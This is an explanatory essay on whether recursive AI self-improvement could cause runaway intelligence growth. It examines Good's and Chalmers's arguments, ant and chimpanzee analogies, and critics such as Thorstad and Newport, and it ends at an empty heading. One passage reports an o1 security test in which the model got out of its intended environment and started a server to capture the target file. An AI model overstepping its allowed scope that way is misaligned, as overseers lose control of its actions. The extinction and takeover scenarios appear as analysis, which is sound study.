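# Recursive self-improvement and the ants analogy: could successive generations of AI produce runaway growth in intelligence?

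## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, long before any machine could take part in such a loop. AI companies now use their current models to write much of the code for the next ones. Some people expect this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that makes machines as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond ants. Others expect useful gains that get harder to find and eventually stop.

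### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its classic form. I. J. Good was a statistician, and his argument fits in a few lines:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
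4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats.
5. Machine intelligence therefore "explodes" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

In step 4, one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good did not spell out this step, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument needs it.

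Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault because they follow mostly from the definition. A machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task also outperforms everyone at designing machines. The later steps need more support, because a machine could be a better designer than any human and still find only small improvements to itself, or need ten years for each one. Good's argument doesn't specify how large the improvements would be or how long they would take, and the dispute over runaway growth is largely about those quantities.

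In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had already predicted an "explosion" once a good enough machine began designing a better one. The mathematician and novelist Vinge quoted the 1965 passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and added that each new round of machines would probably arrive more quickly than the last. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, brought the phrase "recursive self-improvement" into use in the early 2000s. His view is starkest in a summary of his *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), which says that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or go "FOOM" once turned on itself, and that progress at a human pace is very unlikely.

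### How the loop runs today

Good began with a machine that already surpassed every human, but the present-day version starts with much less capable systems, language models. A language model is a neural network that produces text, including computer code, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. Later stages use narrower material, such as worked examples or tasks with a reward for success. All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and carry out experiments.

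A model on its own only produces text. To do research, it needs a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result to the model. A model that works through a long task in this way is called an agent.

Suppose the aim is a model that learns more from the same compute. An agent reads the code and logs of earlier training runs and proposes a change, such as a new algorithm for updating the weights. It writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. (SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real software project and bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's tests.) Changes that raise the score go on to larger trials, since a change that works on a small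 model may fail on a big one. The best go into the training run for the successor. Developers test the successor and put it into the scaffold in place of the old model, so the next pass begins with a better research assistant. Each pass is a generation, and the time it takes is the generation time.

People still do part of this work, but which part has changed quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the change at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 people wrote all the code. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. By June 2026 agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. The company divides its work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). It reports that Claude matches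 or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose what to aim for.

Around the turn of 2026, Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* listed three jobs that AI systems still left to people: setting goals, designing experiments and deciding which changes count as progress. AI systems have since started to do the second. In a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment, but people still set the goal by choosing the problem and defined progress by writing the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

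### What there is to improve

The word "self" suggests a program that edits its own code. Ord uses the term more widely, for systems that modify their own files and for systems that build an entirely new successor, and he lists several places where improvement could enter. With data added, they are these:

- Chips. AI could produce better designs for existing factories, or new tools and processes for making faster chips.
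- Training methods. A more efficient pretraining process delivers the next model sooner, or delivers a more capable model for the same compute. Ord cites early cases, among them a 2016 system that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly.
- Data. Models can generate material for training other models, or themselves. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned from millions of games against itself and from no human games at all.
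- The model's own weights. An AI could develop ways to adjust them further after the main training is over.
- The scaffold. An AI can rewrite the tools, instructions and memory around a model and leave the weights alone.

These routes differ greatly in speed. A new scaffold needs no training run, so a system can test one almost at once. Ord notes that many of the other loops could take months or years per pass, and new chips also need factories.

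Self-improvement compounds only if a system gets better at the abilities it uses to improve itself. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go without human examples and surpassed the best human players, but this didn't make it better at designing Go programs. Today's language models come closer to meeting this condition because they can write code and run experiments, which make up much of AI research.

### Three claims that people run together

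People define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some leading companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the stricter sense, an AI system designing and developing its successor with full autonomy, and said in June 2026 that this had not happened. Ord's definition covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and it includes loops that lead to explosive growth, loops that only speed up progress and loops that die out. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects six decades of definitions, records that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark uses both a "maximalist" sense, in which an AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" sense,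 in which AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This is recursive self-improvement by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's own. Ord's definition is the safer starting point because it leaves autonomy and speed as open questions.

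Three separate claims are in play:

- AI speeds up AI research.
- AI carries out that research without people.
- Progress in AI runs away, meaning that its percentage rate of growth keeps rising.

AI can speed up research without replacing the researchers. If a model writes all the code, researchers can try more ideas, but they still choose which ones to try. The speed-up may then be limited by how fast people can work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

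Full automation need not produce runaway growth, and research might not even be fast at first. Cunningham quotes a set of milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely keep a field going without humans, "painstakingly limping along". A company that dismissed its researchers at this point would have fully automated its AI research, but would do less of it than before. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing all the people would. "Supremacy" is the first milestone at which removing the people would increase output.

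A self-improvement loop can also run without human help and still stop producing improvements. The standard example is a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into instructions a chip can execute. An optimising compiler can make itself faster by compiling its own code. Repeating the process gains nothing more, because the faster version makes exactly the same optimisations as the slower one. Yudkowsky used this example in a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson under the post *Sustained Strong Recursion*. They agreed on little else, but both accepted that a loop whose parts improve one another does not have to accelerate.

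Keeping humans in the loop does not guarantee that improvement will be slow. Vinge thought that people working closely with computers could bring about runaway growth by themselves, and might well do so more easily than a pure AI project.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, drew a related distinction between weak and strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026, writing in a personal capacity. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. He regards this as the historical norm. Smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for further railways, and programmers write software with software. Strong recursion occurs when a technology "can autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". He thinks this has never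 happened, even with humans, because each generation passes on more knowledge than it received but does not design better brains for its children.

Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI but almost none of strong recursion. He tells them apart by asking who sets the tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball suspected that human researchers specified most such tasks, working towards goals that human managers had set.

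The distinction is useful, but it concerns autonomy, not speed. Ball does not use "weak" to mean slow or safe. He calls weak recursion one of the most powerful forces in the history of technology and allows that it could soon raise AI capabilities faster than anything seen so far. (Yudkowsky used "strong recursion" differently in 2008, to mean feedback large enough to keep itself going, whoever was in charge.) The two categories also leave out a wide middle, where an AI plans and executes nearly everything and people choose a few objectives. The trend is toward that middle. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told the Associated Press, in the story that Fortune republished, that Anthropic's own charts show its research moving steadily closer to full autonomy. He and Ball could both be right, since Ball is describing the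 current state of AI research and Aguirre its direction.

### Fizzling out, steady growth and runaway growth

Whoever does the work, the gains from each pass through the loop could shrink until progress stalls, continue at a constant percentage rate (perhaps a higher one than before AI was involved), or arrive at a rate that keeps rising. As a toy example, suppose capability starts at 100 on some agreed scale and AI-assisted research adds 10% in the first year. In the fizzling case, the percentage gain then halves each year. In the steady case it stays at 10%, and in the runaway case it doubles each year.

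| End of year | Fizzling out | Steady growth | Runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 118 | 133 | 185 |
| 4 | 120 | 146 | 333 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 865 |

The fizzling loop never gets past 122. The steady loop has no ceiling and becomes enormous if it lasts. Hardly anyone thinks the growth in the runaway column could continue forever. Ord expects any real process of this kind to reach some limit, which would make the steep stretch the early part of an S-shaped curve. The main question is then how high that limit is.

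All three columns show the same number at the end of the first year, so a speed-up in AI research, even a large and well-measured one, is consistent with all three. Telling them apart would require tracking the percentage growth rate over several generations and separating the effect of AI labour from that of compute, which companies have also been adding.

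## What does the comparison with ants show?

Writers usually mention ants to describe where recursive self-improvement would end, with machines that stand to humans as humans stand to ants. Some use the comparison to argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at practically everything) could wipe out humanity without meaning any harm. Others use it to convey how wide the gap in ability could become, or to argue that people could never understand what such a machine was doing. An argument by analogy infers that two cases which share one feature also share another. These arguments rely on different shared features, so one can fail while another succeeds.

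### Indifference

On his podcast in autumn 2025, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky why he thought catastrophe was so likely. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would get what it most wanted, and that this would not be people living happily ever after. When people put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, he said, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of Yudkowsky, quotes the remark in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025).

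The builder in this picture has enormous power over the ants and no concern for them, and the comparison depends mostly on the lack of concern. The venture capitalist Brad Feld, who calls himself very optimistic about superintelligence, made a similar comparison on his blog in 2016. In his version, people study ants, ride bicycles over their hills, call the exterminator when they get into the kitchen, or live peacefully alongside them on forty acres. The gap in ability is the same in each case, so it doesn't by itself determine how people treat the ants.

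An argument from the gap in intelligence to human extinction needs a reason to think the machine wouldn't care about people, and the comparison with ants doesn't provide one. AI companies train their systems and try to shape how they behave, whereas ants had no part in forming human attitudes. Yudkowsky thinks the companies' attempts will fail, and his evidence comes from AI systems. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a podcast episode from November 2025, Newport plays a clip in which Yudkowsky describes a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The testers had put a file on a server for the model to capture, but the server had failed to start. The model got out of the part of the system it was supposed to work in, started the server and had it copy the file over. Newport thinks o1 was probably reproducing a common workaround from its training text. Under either interpretation, the incident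 is relevant to whether developers can control AI, and that relevance doesn't depend on the comparison with ants.

### The size of the gap

Tim Urban's essay for Wait But Why (2015) popularised the comparison as a way to describe how far machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence. Urban ranks biological minds on a staircase and adds steps above the human one. A machine two steps up would exceed humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, and a machine on the second-highest step of his drawing "would be to us as we are to ants". He distinguishes this gap from a difference in speed. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't assemble an intricate model with custom tools, because it lacks the human capacities for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning.

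Urban also describes a machine climbing the stairs. It might take years to get from the chimpanzee's step to the next one, but only hours per step once it is two steps above humans. Ten steps above, it might climb four steps every second. Urban doesn't derive these times. They illustrate an intelligence explosion, but whether one would happen is the point in dispute.

The staircase also has no units, so a "four-step leap" has no definite size. And it puts all minds in a single order, which present AI systems fit badly. The philosopher Stephen Cave told Radiolab (2025) that they have a completely different profile of skills from any animal. A model that runs a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but is much worse at choosing what to aim for, would not fit on any single step.

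More hardware doesn't reliably mean more intelligence, so neuron counts and brain sizes aren't a reliable way to put numbers on the staircase. They leave out how the parts are connected and what they compute. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives several examples. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the differences between the two lie in the algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Among living people, brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, apparently without a brain twice the size. A human mind, with around a hundred trillion processing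 elements, can also fail a short logic puzzle called the Wason selection task at the first attempt.

The comparison with ants shows that very large gaps between minds exist, but not that another such gap lies above humans. That conclusion requires separate evidence that humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky points to how badly people do at tasks their brains did not evolve for, such as multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a decent reason to think that minds could be more intelligent than ours.

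Room for intelligence above the human level does not mean there is a way to reach it. Ants did not design humans, and humans do not descend from ants. The two lineages separated very long ago, and natural selection worked on each of them without any plan. In the self-improvement loop, each generation of machines would have to build a more intelligent one, but no animal got its intelligence by being built by a less intelligent animal.

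### Incomprehension

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses ants to ask what people could sensibly demand of a superintelligence. In his chapter for a 2026 collection, *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he supposes that ants had somehow been able to "align" humans, that is, to make them do what ants want. He then writes short memoirs from the point of view of these humans.

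In the first, humans build bridges for the ant colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, they don't know what to do. In the second, humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants, so they farm anteaters, drop them next to the colonies and spear them there. Some ants get eaten, and the survivors couldn't understand what an anteater farm is even if someone tried to explain it.

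Stricter rules prevent some of this but cause other losses. If humans are only allowed to give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. If they are allowed to act, but only in ways that ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up on talking to ants about such matters and decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

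This argument depends on whoever gives the instructions lacking, in both cases, the concepts needed to give good ones or to judge the results. The analogy suits that purpose well, and Conitzer acknowledges its limits. Ants could never have brought such a situation about, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. He writes that he is interested only in what the situation would look like and leaves aside how it could arise.

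It's less certain that humans would be in the ants' position. Unlike ants, which can't learn what a planet is, people can learn a great deal that once seemed beyond them, especially with a patient teacher, and perhaps they could eventually understand everything important. Conitzer doubts this, noting that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its birth.

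Yudkowsky discusses a stronger version from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. This view has some support, because any computer that meets a fairly modest standard can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that someone who can't understand linear algebra could, in principle, simulate von Neumann's mind by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. He admits that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within human grasp, but this is weak evidence because people would have trouble imagining the exceptions.

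Urban concludes that there is "no way to know" what a superintelligence would do. If so, nobody can know that it would build over us, as the skyscraper comparison suggests. The two ideas are partly compatible, since a weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves but can safely predict that it will win. However, the player can predict this because he or she knows what counts as winning, and a superintelligence's goal is one of the things in doubt.

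### Chimpanzees and humans

A comparison with chimpanzees at least involves a route. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, and fossils record some of what changed on the human side. Yudkowsky uses that record to argue that improvements to a mind can pay off handsomely:

1. The path from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern humans took about five million years and did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size.
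2. Later improvements don't seem to have taken evolution vastly longer than earlier ones, as they should have if each was much harder to find than the last. (He warns that his short version of this point is badly oversimplified.)
3. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking for 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would take the saving and the brain would shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worth having.
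4. Natural selection achieved all this through random mutation, with no foresight. Researchers who could improve their own minds should do far better.

The third step is ingenious but measures the wrong thing, because evolution rewards surviving offspring, and a small gain in intelligence could bring many more of them or none. Yudkowsky recognises this and says the evidence gives very little quantitative information about the returns on larger brains. The fourth step is the bigger leap, because in the fossil record fairly steady outside pressure improved the brain, whereas in the loop the improved mind has to find the next improvement itself. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty of improving minds is almost certainly different for evolution and for engineers, so the fossils can't establish how hard an AI would find it.

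Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethics and the future of AI and whose essays include "Chimps, Humans, and AI: A Deceptive Analogy", objects to the idea that human power comes mainly from the brain. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, describes human ingenuity as one component in a large system of tools that builds the next tools. In a related critique, he distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence", cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he writes, cars would go no faster and no more energy would be available. People might improve the machines sooner, but most machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physically possible, so their efficiency couldn't double more than a couple of times.

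On this view, comparing a chimpanzee with a human who has a Moon rocket compares an animal with a civilisation. Yudkowsky saw this problem too. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn, so we can't credit better brains with any share of the Moon landing that we already credit to numbers or writing. He answers that culture needed those brains. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one head to another, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years.

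Both men are partly right. Without the change in brains, there would have been no culture to accumulate. But humans went from simple farming to spaceflight in a period when, as Yudkowsky himself infers, there was no strong selection for larger brains. So we can't use the chimpanzee comparison to estimate how much a given improvement in a mind increases its capability, which an argument about the self-improvement loop needs to establish.

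The human leap may also be a one-time event. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they start with much of what people took millennia to work out. If the leap came from starting to accumulate knowledge, AI can't make it a second time. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past that threshold, since AI systems could copy entire skills to one another and people can't. He also gives the counterargument that the first 1% could matter more than everything after it. He tests this against the printing press, which improved on an existing ability and still seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. That is suggestive, but much else was changing at the time.

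### Mistaking the destination for a route

Conitzer describes an end state and leaves open how it could arise, which is legitimate, but it would be a mistake to treat the description as an explanation. If someone asks how machines could get so far ahead of people, saying that they would be to us as we are to ants only restates the conclusion more vividly. Similarly, an artist's impression of a city on Mars could be right in every detail without showing how to get the builders there.

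In his complaint about the Klein interview, Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who wants to spend an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why anyone expects cloned dinosaurs soon, and without a specific answer they would laugh the speaker out of the room. Newport knows that people who expect superintelligence would answer with recursive self-improvement, but he calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that excuses them from explaining how to build the machine.

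In the podcast, Newport calls the underlying error "the philosopher's fallacy". People start from a thought experiment, spend years working out what would follow from it, and gradually forget that the starting point was an assumption. He thinks this happened to Yudkowsky's circle after ChatGPT appeared, and that "if we get superintelligence" became "when we get superintelligence".

Newport is right that a loop with steps of unknown size is not a construction plan. He says Yudkowsky never makes the case, which is true of the interview but not of Yudkowsky's work as a whole. The 2013 paper devotes nearly ninety pages to what a mind could gain by using its abilities to improve itself, and it presents the size of those gains as an open problem. The philosopher's fallacy is an account of how people came to hold a belief. Someone can forget that a premise began as an assumption and still be right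 about it, so Newport needs separate evidence that the premise is improbable.

### Replies to Newport

The most thorough reply appeared in the comments under Newport's essay, from a safety researcher whom another reader calls Steven. He is sceptical of language models and agrees that superintelligence is not coming within five years. But he puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at roughly even, and writes that people routinely plan for things that might happen in that time. Nobody, he says, waits for proof of a fire before moving a space heater away from the curtains. He also changes the dinosaur story so that tens of thousands of experts are spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and founders of the field warn that success could mean human extinction. In that case, he argues, a talk about fences would be sensible.

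This answers the demand for a construction plan. Planning for superintelligence is justified as long as its probability is too high to ignore, and the title of Yudkowsky's recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. But this argument doesn't justify treating superintelligence as inevitable, which was a large part of what Newport objected to.

Another dispute concerns Yudkowsky's reply when Klein asked about people who think progress in language models is slowing. Yudkowsky said he wanted to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn", because he had been worried since 2003. Newport took this as an attempt to shut out critics. Steven and the blogger Dotterrer, in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, both took it to mean that the argument is older than language models and doesn't depend on them. Their reading fits better, since Yudkowsky went on to list the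 methods that did not yet work in 2003. On this view, as Dotterrer puts it, a slowdown in language models would affect when superintelligence arrives but wouldn't settle whether it can arrive.

Steven also argues that human brains use some algorithm to do things far beyond language models, and that the same algorithm could run faster and on a larger scale on chips, even without recursive self-improvement. Another commenter objected that a physical process can still be extremely hard to copy. Mind reading, for example, should also be possible in principle, but nobody seems close to it. This is a fair objection to any confident date for superintelligence. Steven's argument also doesn't depend on language models, so people who rely on it have less reason to treat the rapid progress of those models as evidence that superintelligence is near.

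### Newport's claims about coding

Newport's evidence that the premise was improbable came largely from programming. In late 2025 he wrote that the best coding models struggled to consistently produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. In the podcast he granted that they were good at debugging, completing short pieces of code and making small tools for people who can't program, but he thought their progress was levelling off. He showed a chart of falling traffic to "vibe coding" services, which build a program from a plain-language description. Dotterrer objected that the chart left out popular coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code.

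These claims are out of date. By June 2026, Anthropic's agents were doing hours-long work that went well beyond basic demonstrations, even if we are very skeptical of the company's description of its own product.

The broader claim that nobody knew how to make AI systems build whole new cutting-edge systems on their own has held up better. According to Anthropic, AI systems had still not done this by June 2026.

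Newport also argued that because a language model guesses which text comes next, it could write the code for a smarter-than-human AI only if it had seen such code in training, and no such code exists. This argument is too broad, because it would rule out a model writing any program that is not already in its training text. Dotterrer points out that models learn patterns and can combine them into something new. Training with rewards can also lead a model to solutions that nobody has written down, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. But every game of Go ends with a clear winner, and AI research rarely produces such clear results.

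## If each AI can build a better one, must intelligence run away?

Intelligence need not run away, because each AI can be better than the last without any of them ever passing a fixed ceiling. I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Suppose capability starts at 100 and every AI builds a better successor. The table shows three such sequences. In the first, the initial gain is 50 points and each later gain is half the one before. In the second, capability rises by 10 points each generation, and in the third, by 10%.

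| Generation | Gain halves each time | 10 points each time | 10% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 175 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 197 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 199.9 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | just under 200 | 600 | 11,739 |

If each gain is half the previous one, the total after *n* generations is 200 − 100/2ⁿ, which gets arbitrarily close to 200 but never reaches it. If each generation improves by 10%, the total after fifty generations is about 117 times the starting value, although the halving sequence is ahead for the first seven. "Each AI can build a better one" is true in every column, so it can't explain why their outcomes differ.

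Sceptics also have to show how fast the gains will shrink, because shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If the gains are 100/2, then 100/3, then 100/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but very slowly, taking more than twelve thousand generations to reach 1,000.

The length of a generation can also vary. Fifty generations take about four years at one a month and a century at one every two years. If every generation takes the same time, the 10% column shows steady exponential growth. It becomes runaway growth only if the percentage gain rises or the generations get shorter.

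### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to close the gap in Good's argument by stating every premise. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

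1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

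To support premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues, as Yudkowsky later did, that engineers with foresight should outdo evolution, which had none.

Premise 2 depends on whether people build the first AI by a method they can improve to get a more intelligent one. Chalmers gives human reproduction as an example of a method that doesn't work this way, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children geniuses. Simulating a brain more exactly doesn't make it smarter either. Machine learning does allow such improvement, because people can use a better learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

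Premise 3 is Good's step, and Chalmers rebuilds it like this:

- Call the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀". Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them.
- A later system counts as the next in the series only if the previous one created it and it is more intelligent by at least δ.
- If every system in the series can create the next, the series climbs by steps that never fall below δ, and it eventually reaches AI++.

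The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that intelligence would approach a limit if the increases shrank exponentially. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definition already excludes such increases. He is right, because gains that keep halving soon fall below any fixed minimum δ. But a definition can't guarantee that the next system will exist. To show that it will, Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion.

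Suppose the thesis is true and AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. Then the best system AI₁ can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best AI₀ could design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₁ can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to that system and to each one after it.

Chalmers says explicitly that the thesis only has to hold over a limited range. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough if each is 10% more intelligent than the last. His argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Some narrower ability, such as programming, could amplify itself in the same way, and we would care about the result as long as other abilities rose with it. This partly answers the objection that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, though it's an open question whether skill at programming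 brings skill at, say, making peace.

Even if the thesis is true, it gives a constant percentage gain per generation, which isn't yet runaway growth. The acceleration comes from a separate claim about speed. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AI designers running on the computers they design, with speed doubling every two years of their subjective time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers combines this with a 10% gain in intelligence per generation to get a literal singularity, then points out that the laws of physics would stop it well short of infinity. (Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete.)

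### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers offers little evidence for this thesis, though much depends on it. He says that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next generation more than 10% more intelligent. As an example, he suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, design a computer when an average human would have designed nothing of importance.

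He also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks a deliberate decision not to build such systems is more likely to prevent an explosion. In his reply, he regretted that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on proportionality, and said that his argument might largely depend on it.

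A teacher in one of his audiences, at Berkeley, proposed a good test of the reasoning, which is to apply it to a "superteacher" whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers also teach teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone believes this. People have taught teachers for a very long time without an explosion, and the obvious explanation is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI design may be different, because engineers can rebuild a program but teachers can't rebuild a pupil's brain. The argument then depends on that difference, and someone has to show that it is large enough to cause an explosion.

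The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in the Turing example. First, it covers only the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over a long series of improvements. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers. And it's odd to call the difference in design ability small when the evidence for it is how much more he achieved.

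Both criticisms succeed. They leave the proportionality thesis without support, which isn't the same as showing it to be false.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad also gives his own reasons to expect growth to slow. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that growth would keep accelerating until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

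Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He therefore treats sustained acceleration as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. That standard is fair for a claim that intelligence will rise to infinity within months, but it seems too demanding for Chalmers's weaker conclusion, which would follow from 49 gains of 10% spread over decades.

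Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easiest fish first, and the rest are harder to catch. He argues that handing research to an AI doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the remaining problems and not in the researcher. This is true, but recursive self-improvement also supplies more and better researchers. Total output can rise even as each discovery gets harder, so we would have to measure which effect is larger to know whether progress slows.

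He then turns to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as it was, the whole process is only ten times faster. AI research includes slow parts, such as building factories and generating power, that nobody expects to speed up a thousandfold overnight. I think this is the best of his reasons. A generation that took a year would still shrink to about five weeks, but no further, so growth could not run away through generations getting ever shorter. The argument is much weaker against superintelligence itself, because the generations could continue at five weeks each.

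Physical limits work in a similar way. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and forcing more energy through a chip overheats it. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet obstacles like these eventually. Nearly everyone agrees, including Chalmers, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which is hard to believe.

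The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially, according to a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The post argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, an AI's output as a designer would rise only slowly with its intelligence, and intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

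This is a real possibility, but the chess ratings are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score 64%, so every 100 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about 1.8. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had warned that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. We would need to measure how good a system is at designing its successor, and neither transistor counts nor chess ratings capture that.

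### Bostrom's route to runaway growth

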